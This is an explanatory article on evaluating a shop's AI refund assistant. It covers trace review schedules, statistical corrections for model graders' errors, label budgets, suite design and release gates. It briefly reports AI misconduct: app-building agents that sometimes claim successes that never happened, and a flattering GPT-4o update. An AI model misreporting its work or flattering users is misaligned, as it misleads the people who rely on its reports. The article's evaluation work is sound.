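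A rough calculation can show whether a test is worth running on every change. Suppose one change in 100 breaks the step where the customer agrees to the refund. Grading 300 runs with GPT-6 Astra costs $10.50, so running the test on every change pays for itself if an unnoticed break would cost the shop more than $1,050. With Haiku 5.5, the threshold is $10.50. But tokens may be the smaller expense. If the grader wrongly fails 5 good runs in 90, someone has to read about 17 false alarms after each change, which costs about $65. Husain and Shankar prefer program checks for tests that run on every change, and false alarms are a good reason to agree.

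If a fault has never occurred, they advise teams to provoke it at least once before building a test for it. If nobody can make the assistant issue a refund without agreement, the shop may be paying to guard against something that doesn't happen.

A test that nearly always passes can also hide improvement. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests to measure those gains. But once a team changes its tests, it can't compare new scores directly with old ones. Husain and Shankar suggest tracking the long-term trend with product figures instead, such as how many customers leave.

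### Fixed cases and live chats

Before a release, the shop picks cases for which it knows the right refund and runs the assistant on them. It can test the old and new versions on the same cases, and a failure doesn't harm any customers. Husain and Shankar say such sets often grow to 100 or more cases, covering the main features, past bugs and known unusual situations. Because the team hand-picked the cases, the pass rate doesn't show how often the assistant fails with real customers.

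Live chats do show that, but they come without reference answers. Nobody has worked out in advance what the customer with the cracked kettle should get back. Anthropic lists "ground truth" as both a strength and a weakness of monitoring live traffic, since the team sees how the agent performs with real customers but often has nothing to grade it against.

The shop can still check live chats against rules, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. That rule would catch a $480 refund on the kettle order but miss a $70 one, because the customer paid $70 in all. For other questions, the shop needs a model grader that works without a reference answer, or a person who looks up the order. Husain and Shankar suggest running cheap checks on every chat and an expensive grader on a nightly sample. These graders run after the customer has received the reply, so they can limit the damage from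 a fault but not prevent it.

### How often people should read

For human review, Husain and Shankar recommend reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations, repeated attempts or chats flagged by an automated check. They also suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks. A new feature needs a full analysis every week until its faults settle into a pattern, while a mature one may need it only once a month. They also recommend repeating the analysis after any major change, incident or rise in complaints.

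This advice comes from practitioners' work with teams, and they call their guide a set of "sharp opinions" that don't apply everywhere. They cite no experiment comparing review schedules. At five minutes a chat, the schedule would take the head of support between 12 and 23 hours a month, or about $550 to $1,100. The shop could read fewer chats if the assistant hasn't changed for weeks and the last 100 showed nothing new. If the shop has just changed the model, it should read the next 100 chats without waiting for the end of the month.

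## How can a small set of human labels correct an automated score?

On the shop's budget, the model graders give 30,000 verdicts a month and the head of support gives 160. With so many verdicts, a grader's pass rate hardly varies by chance, but it may be wrong in the same direction every month. The head of support's labels don't have that bias, but 160 are too few for a precise figure. Combining the two can give an estimate that is more precise than the labels alone and that matches, on average, what the head of support would have found by labelling every reply. It can't correct mistakes in the labels themselves.

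### How a grader's errors distort the pass rate

Let t be the share of replies that are truly good, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader passes a share q₁ of the good replies and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones. Its average pass rate p is therefore:

p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)t + (1 − q₀)

Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, for which p = 0.6t + 0.3:

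| True pass rate | Grader's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

If a new prompt raises the true pass rate from 60% to 70%, the grader's figure rises by only six points. That figure is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. At 75% the errors cancel, because good replies that the grader fails and bad replies that it passes each make up 7.5% of all replies.

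A grader can therefore look unbiased by coincidence. The grader in the first section, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 50%, passed 90 out of 100 replies when 90 were good. If the share of good replies fell to 80%, it would still pass about 86%, so the shop would see less than half of the drop.

### Working back from the error rates

If the shop knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for t:

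t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a grader's pass rate of 72%, it gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.70, the true rate in the table.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures, and the correction can give an impossible answer. If the grader passed only 25% of a batch, the formula would give a true rate of −8%.

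In practice, the shop has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from labelled replies, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where n is the number of automated verdicts, m₁ the number of labelled good replies and m₀ the number of labelled bad ones:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from grading only a sample of replies, the second from uncertainty about the specificity, and the third from uncertainty about the sensitivity. Suppose the grader passes 72% of 1,000 replies, and the shop has labelled 50 good replies and 50 bad ones. The three terms then make up 14%, 26% and 60% of the total. The corrected rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 12.5 points.

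Grading 20,000 replies instead of 1,000 narrows the margin only to 11.6 points, and grading a million would hardly narrow it further. The extra verdicts give a more precise estimate of the grader's 72% pass rate, but they don't show how often the grader is wrong. Only more human labels can shrink the second and third terms.

The mix of labels also matters a little. In this example, the best split of 100 labels is about 40 bad replies and 60 good ones, which narrows the margin to 11.4 points. With a true pass rate of 90%, the best split is about 15 bad and 85 good, because an error in the specificity affects only the bad replies and barely moves the overall rate when few replies are bad. A shop that wants to know how many faults its grader misses still needs to label many bad replies.

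The shop could get a margin narrower than 11.6 points by ignoring the grader. If the head of support labelled 100 random replies and reported the share that passed, the margin would be 9 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score does better, assuming unlimited verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both rates must exceed about 85% if half the replies are good or, by the same formula, about 93% if nine in ten are good. They also tested graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. According to their 2026 conference poster, none was yet accurate enough for corrected scores to clearly do better.

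### Measuring the difference directly

A second method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the score without estimating the two error rates. The shop averages the grader's verdicts over all the replies it wants to evaluate. It then takes a random sample of those replies, subtracts the grader's verdict from the human verdict on each, and adds the average difference to the grader's average.

Suppose the head of support labels 100 random chats from a week of 5,000:

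| | Head of support passes | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled chats | 74% | 75% |
| The other 4,900 chats | Unknown | 72% |

On the labelled chats, the human pass rate is one point below the grader's, so the estimate is 72 − 1 = 71%. Starting from the labels gives the same estimate. The head of support passed 74% of the labelled chats, but the grader's pass rate was three points higher on those chats than on the others. The labelled chats were therefore probably a little better than average, and subtracting the three points gives 74 − 3 = 71%.

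An unreliable grader's verdicts are poor evidence that the sample was better than average. A tuned version of the method, PPI++, therefore multiplies the three-point adjustment by a weight between 0, which ignores the grader, and 1, which gives the plain method. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts correlate with the human ones. If the grader wrongly failed 7 of the 100 chats and wrongly passed 8, the weight is about 0.6 and the estimate is 74 − 0.6 × 3 = 72.2%.

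Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They proved that, with large samples, plain prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach. Their formulas give the number of random labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 human labels used alone, assuming unlimited grader verdicts:

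| Method | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70%, 70% of replies good | Sensitivity 94%, specificity 50%, 90% of replies good |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 167 | 406 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 76 | 111 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 63 | 80 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It doesn't use the head of support's 74% pass rate on a random sample, which is good evidence about the overall pass rate.

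Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They used 10% of each dataset (40 to 50 votes) as labels and had two OpenAI models grade the rest. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, almost the whole scale. The raw scores were the least reliable, and in several cases their intervals never contained the true rate. The conference's plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* makes a weaker claim than the theorem, describing the approach that calibrates on human labels as "often, though not always, more reliable".

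*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports how the method worked at Amazon. One test used a public set of shopping searches to estimate what share of the top four results was relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled searches alone would give. The verdicts cost $946, but 3,000 of them would have given almost the same precision. In a live search system, 100 labels and 8,400 verdicts correctly ranked three versions, as an A/B test later confirmed. The uncorrected verdicts did not distinguish the versions.

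Xu and Sun note that the tuned method often improves little on human labels alone, and attribute this to graders that are accurate on some kinds of case and misleading on others. When the method gives all the grader's verdicts the same weight, the useful and misleading information can cancel out. They propose using the verdicts only for cases where they help, and using the labels to estimate which cases those are.

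A more general relative of the method, the doubly robust estimator, lets the shop label some kinds of chat more often than others. A statistical model first predicts the human verdict for every chat, using the grader's verdict and perhaps other facts such as the chat's length. For each labelled chat, the shop divides the difference between the human verdict and the prediction by the probability that the chat had of being chosen:

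estimate = average over all chats of [prediction + (human verdict − prediction) / probability of labelling]

The second part is zero for chats without a label. If the shop labels one long chat in 10 and one short chat in 100, each difference on a long chat counts 10 times and each difference on a short chat counts 100 times. The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Here the shop sets the probabilities itself, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The shop has to record the probabilities and give every chat some chance of being selected. A chat that the head of support picked because it looked interesting has no known probability, so it can't be included in the calculation.

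### How many labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned this estimator into a formula for planning a study. A team first decides how many human labels it would need with no grader at all, n*. It then chooses a number of model ratings, N, and solves for the number of human labels, n:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((N − n)/n)(1 − R²)]

R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the best predictions of them from the model's ratings. It is 0 if the model's ratings are useless and 1 if they predict the human ratings perfectly. In Kim's example, a team has an R² of 0.70 and wants the precision that 200 human labels alone would give. With 2,000 model ratings, it needs only 65 human labels. Even with more model ratings, it would need at least 200 × (1 − R²) = 60.

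An R² of 0.70 is high for a model grader. If a person and a grader pass about the same share of replies, the correlation between their yes-or-no verdicts equals Cohen's kappa, so an R² of 0.70 requires a kappa of about 0.84. The graders of software criticisms, exam answers and financial reports in the fourth section had kappas of 0.64 to 0.74, or an R² of roughly 0.4 to 0.55. The team would need 106 labels instead of 65 if R² were 0.5, and 164 with the grader from the first section, whose kappa was 0.44.

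The team has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and Kim warns that overestimating it leads to collecting too few labels. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the real figure is 0.40, the 65 labels give the precision of only 106 labels. Planning with a deliberately low estimate guards against this.

Labels are most useful where the grader is worst at predicting them. If the grader's scores almost always match the head of support's labels on simple refunds, another label on a simple refund will probably just confirm the grader's score. A label on a chat with three requests is more likely to reveal an error. In another of Kim's examples, 1,000 cases fall into two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 labels takes at least 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second.

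This reduces the number of labels only slightly, because labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 102 labels. The best labelling rate rises with the square root of the unexplained variation, so even a large difference in the grader's quality between the groups leads to only a moderate difference in the best rates. Kim found reductions of up to 12.9% in the most favourable case and barely 2% in a more ordinary one.

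A team also needs labels to find out where the grader is weak. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated a procedure that uses a first round of labels to decide where to place the second. With 20,000 cases, its variance was 7.6% above the ideal, compared with 7.7% for plain random labelling. It was clearly better only with 100,000 cases or more. For a shop with 5,000 chats a week, a simple random sample is the sensible choice.

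The shop should also decide the number of labels in advance. If the head of support labels a few chats a day and stops as soon as the interval looks decisive, an ordinary 95% interval can no longer be relied on to contain the true rate 95% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 cases. The ordinary interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%.

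### When live replies differ from the labelled ones

So far, the labels have come from the same replies that the shop wants to measure. Because labels are expensive, a team will want to reuse old ones. Whether it can depends on what has changed since they were collected.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of good replies, t, differs between the labelled set and live traffic, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. This means the grader must pass good replies at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for bad replies.

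Suppose the shop made its labelled set when 70% of replies were good and the grader passed 72%. A fault in the assistant then reduces the true rate to 50%, and the grader passes 0.6 × 50 + 30 = 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true rate, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old difference of two points and gives 58%. The difference is now ten points because the grader has more bad replies to pass by mistake.

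The correction ignores how many of the labelled replies are good. This made it much less precise earlier, but it protects the correction here and lets the shop use a labelled set that deliberately contains many failures. The two groups of researchers recommend different methods because they have different labels in mind. Lee and colleagues expect a team to label a set once and keep it, while Chen and colleagues assume the labelled set is a random sample of the outputs under evaluation and leave changes between the two sets to future work.

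The error rates can change if customers start writing longer or more complicated messages. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert labels, in which three model graders had a sensitivity of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ in other ways, but error rates measured on short runs would be wrong for long ones.

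Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long replies, correcting each group's score and then averaging. This works for a few groups, but each group needs labelled examples of both good and bad replies. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 labels, only about 80% of the new cases fell into groups with at least five good and five bad examples. The average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when they labelled a random 12% of the new cases and used the doubly robust method.

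### When a new version changes the grader's errors

A new version of the assistant can also change the grader's error rates, even if the grader and the customers stay the same. Suppose the shop switches to a model that writes more convincingly, so its wrong replies sound more plausible. The true pass rate stays at 70% and the grader's sensitivity at 90%, but the grader's specificity falls from 70% to 60%. The grader then passes 75% of replies, up from 72%. If the shop corrects this score with the old error rates, it gets (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 75%, up from 70%. The correction increases the false gain from three points to five.

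Ameur and colleagues derive the general error. If the new version's rates are q₁′ and q₀′, the corrected score is wrong by:

[t(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − t)(q₀ − q₀′)] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction removes the bias that both versions share but magnifies any new bias. Using prediction-powered inference with old labels does not avoid this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that adjusting the method so that one model's labels can serve for another requires a weight of 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

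Fiedler also tested the problem on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model. Two other models acted as graders:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, Mistral Large grading | Gemma's estimated lead, Gemma 4 31B grading |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −21.8 |
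| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared labels, the correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% intervals clearly excluded the true value. With separate labels, the Rogan-Gladen method no longer gave a wrong result with high confidence, but its intervals were about 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference put the correct model ahead, but it overstated the lead.

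The graders were far worse at judging Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53), so measuring J for each model would have given a warning. Fiedler recommends reporting both values and their difference, but a small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

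A grader's errors can differ even between successive versions of one product, which might seem more alike than models from two companies. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the benchmark's tests as the reference. Three model graders compared each pair, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons their errors differed detectably between the versions. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of that increase comes from chance errors in the estimated rates, which the division by J also magnifies. The tests themselves are imperfect, as OpenAI's audit found, and no human has yet reviewed the patches.

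On the same tasks, more capable agents also had more of their failed patches accepted. Li found the same association in a second coding agent. If it also holds for support replies, a shop's grader will accept more of the assistant's wrong replies as the assistant improves.

To correct the grader's scores for the new version, the shop needs fresh labels on a random sample of that version's replies. At the two minutes a label assumed in the budget, 100 labels would cost about $157. With these labels, prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate whatever the grader's new error rates are. Many teams rerun their grader on an old set of labelled outputs to check that it still works. That reveals a change in the grader, but Li points out that it can't reveal a new kind of mistake on the new version's outputs, because the old set contains none of those outputs.

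To compare two versions, the head of support can label both versions' replies to the same test cases. The grader adds little to this comparison. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, the grader's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, equivalent to about eight extra tasks. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and the grader helps only if it grades both replies correctly.

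### The most that a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with an ideal correction, human labels on a random sample combined with a grader's verdicts are worth at most 1/(1 − R²) times as many labels alone. They also proved that R² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, so the grader can at best double the value of the labels, however many verdicts the team collects. The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, an agreement rate of at least 50% and a method that is right on average.

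A grader's agreement with human labels can come almost entirely from the model's success, so high agreement doesn't ensure a high R². Suppose that 990 of 1,000 replies are good, and a grader catches all 10 bad ones but wrongly fails 10 good ones. It is right 99% of the time, but its R² is 0.495. The grader in the first section was right on 90 replies when 90 were good. Its R² is 0.20, so each human label used with it is worth only 1.25 labels without the grader.

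In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model graded a much weaker one. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the gain, but not beyond a factor of two when the model being graded was at least as good as the grader.

A grader can do better when judging a reply is easier than writing it. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to four instead of two. Kim's example, in which 65 labels replace 200, therefore requires a grader that makes clearly fewer mistakes than the feature. The shop might have such a grader for the waiting time, since the grader only has to compare one phrase with the policy. But the grader has to improve as the assistant does. Once 98% of replies give the right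 waiting time, a grader that is right 98% of the time can at best halve the number of labels the shop needs.

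## How do the three fit together in one suite?

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases and graders that a team runs together. The refund assistant's suite would start small and grow, because most of its contents would come from mistakes the assistant makes.

### From prototype to live product

No customer has chatted with the prototype assistant yet, but the shop has years of emails to its support staff. Anthropic advises teams to start with the checks they already make by hand, along with bug reports and support requests. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a great start, because early changes tend to have large effects. If a new prompt raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, 50 cases are enough to detect it. The shop would need about 1,900 separate cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 94% to 96%.

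Old emails don't cover every kind of request, but a model can write some of the missing ones. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest first listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether they have written before. Someone writes 20 combinations by hand, and a model adds more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a message, so "late parcel, angry, second message" might become "I wrote on Monday and I STILL don't have my lamp." Invented messages can reveal a fault, but they can't show how common it is among real customers.

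At this point the shop needs only two kinds of grading. A program compares the refund in the database with the amount the policy allows, and the head of support reads 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. The shop adds the checklist later, once the head of support has seen which faults recur.

When the assistant goes live, the shop also needs checks that run before the customer sees a reply. Husain and Shankar call these guardrails. One might block any refund larger than the customer paid and pass the chat to a person. A guardrail has to be fast, and it should rarely block a good output, since every false alarm interrupts a customer. For both reasons, Husain and Shankar would almost never use a slow model grader as a guardrail.

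### Should the tests come before the feature?

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evaluations for a planned ability before the agent has it, then works until the agent passes. Asked whether teams should do this, Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no." They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that guesses at faults in advance will waste time on measurements that have no effect on quality. They prefer to write evaluators for errors they have already found.

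The two positions overlap. Anthropic also wants the first tasks to come from real failures, and Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors. A full refund for a damaged item is such a constraint, so both would probably let the shop write that check before the prototype works.

Anthropic does disagree with Husain and Shankar about what to do when a team can't yet state its goals exactly. Suppose the shop plans to let the assistant arrange replacements as well as refunds. Anthropic would write the tests first, because two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about unusual cases, and they have to settle the disagreement to write a test. A team that waits too long has to infer its criteria from a live system. Husain and Shankar would first build a rough version and read its traces,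 because they expect the team's idea of a good replacement chat to change once it has seen some.

Anthropic says it often builds features that work "well enough" today as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. If a test nearly always fails now, running it on the next model will show whether the bet paid off. Such a test is less useful to a shop that needs a working assistant by spring.

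Neither guide cites an experiment comparing the two approaches. The study of criteria drift gives Husain and Shankar some support on checklists, but it has little bearing on program checks. A test case with a known right outcome also takes minutes to write, so a wrong guess wastes little work. A model grader needs a hundred or more labelled outputs, which don't exist until the feature does. The shop could therefore write test cases and program checks early and leave the model graders until it has traces to read.

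### How some companies built theirs

Even the examples that Anthropic gives mostly follow the order that Husain and Shankar prefer. Claude Code started with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. Anthropic later added evaluations for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and then for broader ones such as over-engineering. The team behind Bolt, whose agent builds apps, began building evaluations only after many people were using it. Anthropic says the team took three months to build a system that analyses the code with software, tests the apps with agents that control a browser, and uses models to grade matters such as whether the agent followed instructions.

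Descript, the video-editing company, first graded outputs by hand. Its product team then wrote criteria for model graders, which people still check periodically. The criteria cover whether the agent avoided breaking anything, did what the user asked and did it well. Descript runs one suite for quality and another for regressions. Its engineers Zhu and Arasanipalai say they now base the work on signs that real users are dissatisfied.

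Create, which also has an app-building agent, runs its evaluations daily on a selected set of prompts and reports that they have caught regressions and confirmed improvements. *Creating Meaningful Evaluations for Agentic App Builders* (2025) explains that such a team has to run the finished app because a model that only reads the code misses bugs in how the app works and sometimes reports a success that never happened. The two accounts use nearly the same sample request, so they may describe the same system.

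These success stories all come from the companies or a supplier, so they are better evidence of how teams organise a suite than of how many faults it catches.

### From a note to a regression test

The head of support found the unanswered question about Saturday by reading traces, and in five of the first 30, the model did not respond to part of the customer's message. The shop should try to fix this before building a grader. Husain and Shankar advise automating checks only for failures that persist after a change to the prompt, because the original prompt often didn't specify what the team wanted. The shop adds "Answer every question the customer asks" to the prompt, and the head of support reads another 100 random chats. Suppose six still leave a question unanswered. At 5,000 chats a week, that rate would affect about 300 customers a week, so an automated check is worth building.

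The shop uses a model grader for this check because a program that searched the reply for "Saturday" would wrongly fail "It will be with you the day after tomorrow" and wrongly pass "Have a lovely Saturday!" The shop gives the grader this criterion: "Every question in the customer's messages gets an answer, or the assistant says that it can't answer." The grader receives the whole conversation, since the answer may come before the final reply.

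An assistant that always says "Yes, it will arrive on time" would meet this criterion. For the kettle case, the shop also stores a reference answer, "No, Monday at the earliest", and a model checks whether the reply agrees with it. If the assistant has a tool that looks up delivery dates, a program can check that the assistant used it before making a promise.

Once the shop has used the head of support's labels to check how often the grader is wrong, it makes the kettle chat a test case. It also adds variations, such as a customer who asks two things in one sentence and a customer who asks nothing extra. The assistant fails some of these cases at first, which gives the developers something to work on. When it passes them nearly every time, the developers move them to the regression set. The shop also runs the same grader on a sample of live chats. When the grader or a reader finds a chat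 in which the assistant leaves a question unanswered in a new way, the shop makes that chat a test case too.

### Faults to leave with people

Some faults only need a repair. If the assistant gives no tracking link because it can't look one up, the shop has to build that function before it can grade the result.

Other faults should stay with human reviewers because nobody can write a rule for them that two colleagues would apply in the same way. The head of support may feel that replies have become "a bit cold" without being able to say why. That feeling can be a good reason to delay a release, as OpenAI learned from its flattering update to GPT-4o, but it isn't yet a criterion. A fault should also stay with people if it is too rare to provide enough labelled examples, or if the model grader keeps doing badly on the ones the shop has.

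Husain and Shankar warn against relying on machine translation to review chats in a language nobody on the team speaks, because tone depends on social norms that a translation may lose. If the shop starts selling in Poland, it will need a reviewer who knows Polish customers.

### Turning verdicts into a release decision

A single run can produce many verdicts. In Anthropic's sample test, a frustrated customer wants a refund. A model applies three criteria, including one on empathy, while programs check that the refund went through, that it was no more than $100 and that the chat took no more than ten turns. A team can combine such verdicts into a weighted score, require a pass from every grader, or mix the two.

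To decide whether to release a version, the shop has to combine the verdicts from all its test cases. Blocking checks are the simplest method. If the assistant refunds the wrong amount, the release stops, whatever else has improved. But two versions that pass the blocking checks may still differ a lot in quality.

An all-must-pass rate does reflect those differences, but it doesn't show which check failed, and it includes the graders' mistakes. If three model graders each pass 94% of good outputs and err independently, a faultless assistant will score only 83%. Lenient graders raise the rate instead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a release gate based on a model's scores passes more responses than the same gate based on trusted labels. It recommends reporting false passes and false fails for each checklist line, so the team knows which lines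 to rewrite.

A weighted score hides trades between faults. Here are two versions of the refund assistant, with the points from the shop's checklist:

| Criterion | Points | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer agreed before the refund | 5 | 99% | 96% |
| The reply states the sum | 3 | 95% | 96% |
| The reply gives the right waiting time | 2 | 80% | 92% |
| The reply explains what to do with the item | 2 | 85% | 93% |
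| Weighted score | | 92.5% | 94.8% |

The score rises by more than two points, although refunds without the customer's agreement go from 1% of runs to 4%.

Anthropic still recommends partial credit. It says a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for developers who want to see progress, but it is a poor argument for a release, since neither agent issues the refund.

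### Running each case more than once

The shop already runs every case three times. If the assistant handles a case correctly 75% of the time, the chance that all three runs succeed is 0.75³, or 42%. Anthropic recommends measuring how often all runs succeed for agents that serve customers, who expect reliability every time. The chance that at least one of the three runs succeeds is 98%, but that figure only suits tools whose users can discard the failures.

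When the average success rate is 75%, the share of cases that succeed three times in a row depends on how the failures are spread. If 75 of the 100 cases always succeed and 25 always fail, the share is 75%, and the developers should look at the 25 that fail. If every case has a 75% chance of succeeding on each run, the share is about 42%, and the assistant is unreliable on all of them.

More runs also make a blocking check stricter. An assistant that avoids a fault 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without it, so a rule that allows no failures would block 95% of releases. That may be right if the fault is giving a refund without the customer's agreement, because a 1% failure rate across 5,000 weekly chats would affect 50 customers a week. If the fault is leaving out an instruction about the broken kettle, the shop should allow some failures. In both cases, someone should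 read the failed traces first, in case the grader was wrong. Anthropic adds that runs can fail together for a technical reason, such as a shortage of memory, in which case three failures are no more informative than one.

A team can also repeat the grading. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational product whose evaluators raised too many false alarms. Its developers gave each kind of failure its own evaluator and ran the same model several times on the same rubric. Repetition can remove verdicts that change by chance, but not mistakes that the grader makes every time. The developers didn't compare the results with human labels, so they may have filtered out reports of real faults along with the false alarms.

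### When the verdicts conflict

Suppose the shop tries a new prompt. Both versions pass all the program checks, and the all-must-pass rate on the checklist rises from 84% to 91%. The head of support then compares 40 pairs of replies without knowing which version produced each reply, and prefers the old version's reply in 28 of them. If there were no real preference, a split that uneven would occur in only about one in 60 such tests.

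Averaging the two results would settle nothing, because they measure different things. The shop should go back to the 28 pairs and ask for a reason in each case:

| Why the old reply seemed better | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The new reply recites the policy before answering | 15 |
| The old reply promises the money sooner | 6 |
| The new reply sounds cold | 4 |
| No clear reason | 3 |

The six votes for old replies that promised a quicker refund shouldn't count if those replies had the waiting time wrong. The checklist caught that mistake, but the head of support was reading quickly and liked the shorter wait. Without those votes, the split is 22 to 12, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. But 15 of the 22 votes have the same cause. The new prompt makes the assistant include everything in the policy, the checklist gives credit for each item included, and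 no criterion covers what the customer has to read first.

The shop's best option is probably a third version that keeps the correct waiting times and answers the customer's question at the start. It would add a criterion for this and repeat both tests. If it has to choose between the existing versions, it should compare the harm each one does. The new version looks better, because reciting a policy wastes a few seconds of the customer's time, while a wrong waiting time leads to a worried customer and another chat. If the reviewer had noticed that the new version was talking customers out of valid claims, the shop should have kept the old one, whatever the checklist score.

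When the harm is hard to compare, an A/B test can measure something both sides care about, such as how many customers write again within a week. The test needs enough traffic and takes days or weeks. Before the results come in, the shop should also name who will make the final decision, so that people can't each pick the number that suits them.

### Do the layers back each other up?

Anthropic compares a combination of methods to the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which each layer has holes but another layer catches what slips through. How well this works depends on whether the layers miss the same faults. Suppose program checks, a model grader and human reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of faults (0.3³) will get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, 30% will get through, and two of the layers will add nothing.

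Most real cases lie in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two graders with miss rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 30%, this is 9% plus 21% times ρ. The answer for three layers depends on a further assumption. The table uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which some faults are harder than others for every layer:

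| Correlation between misses | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2.7% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 8.3% |
| 0.39 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

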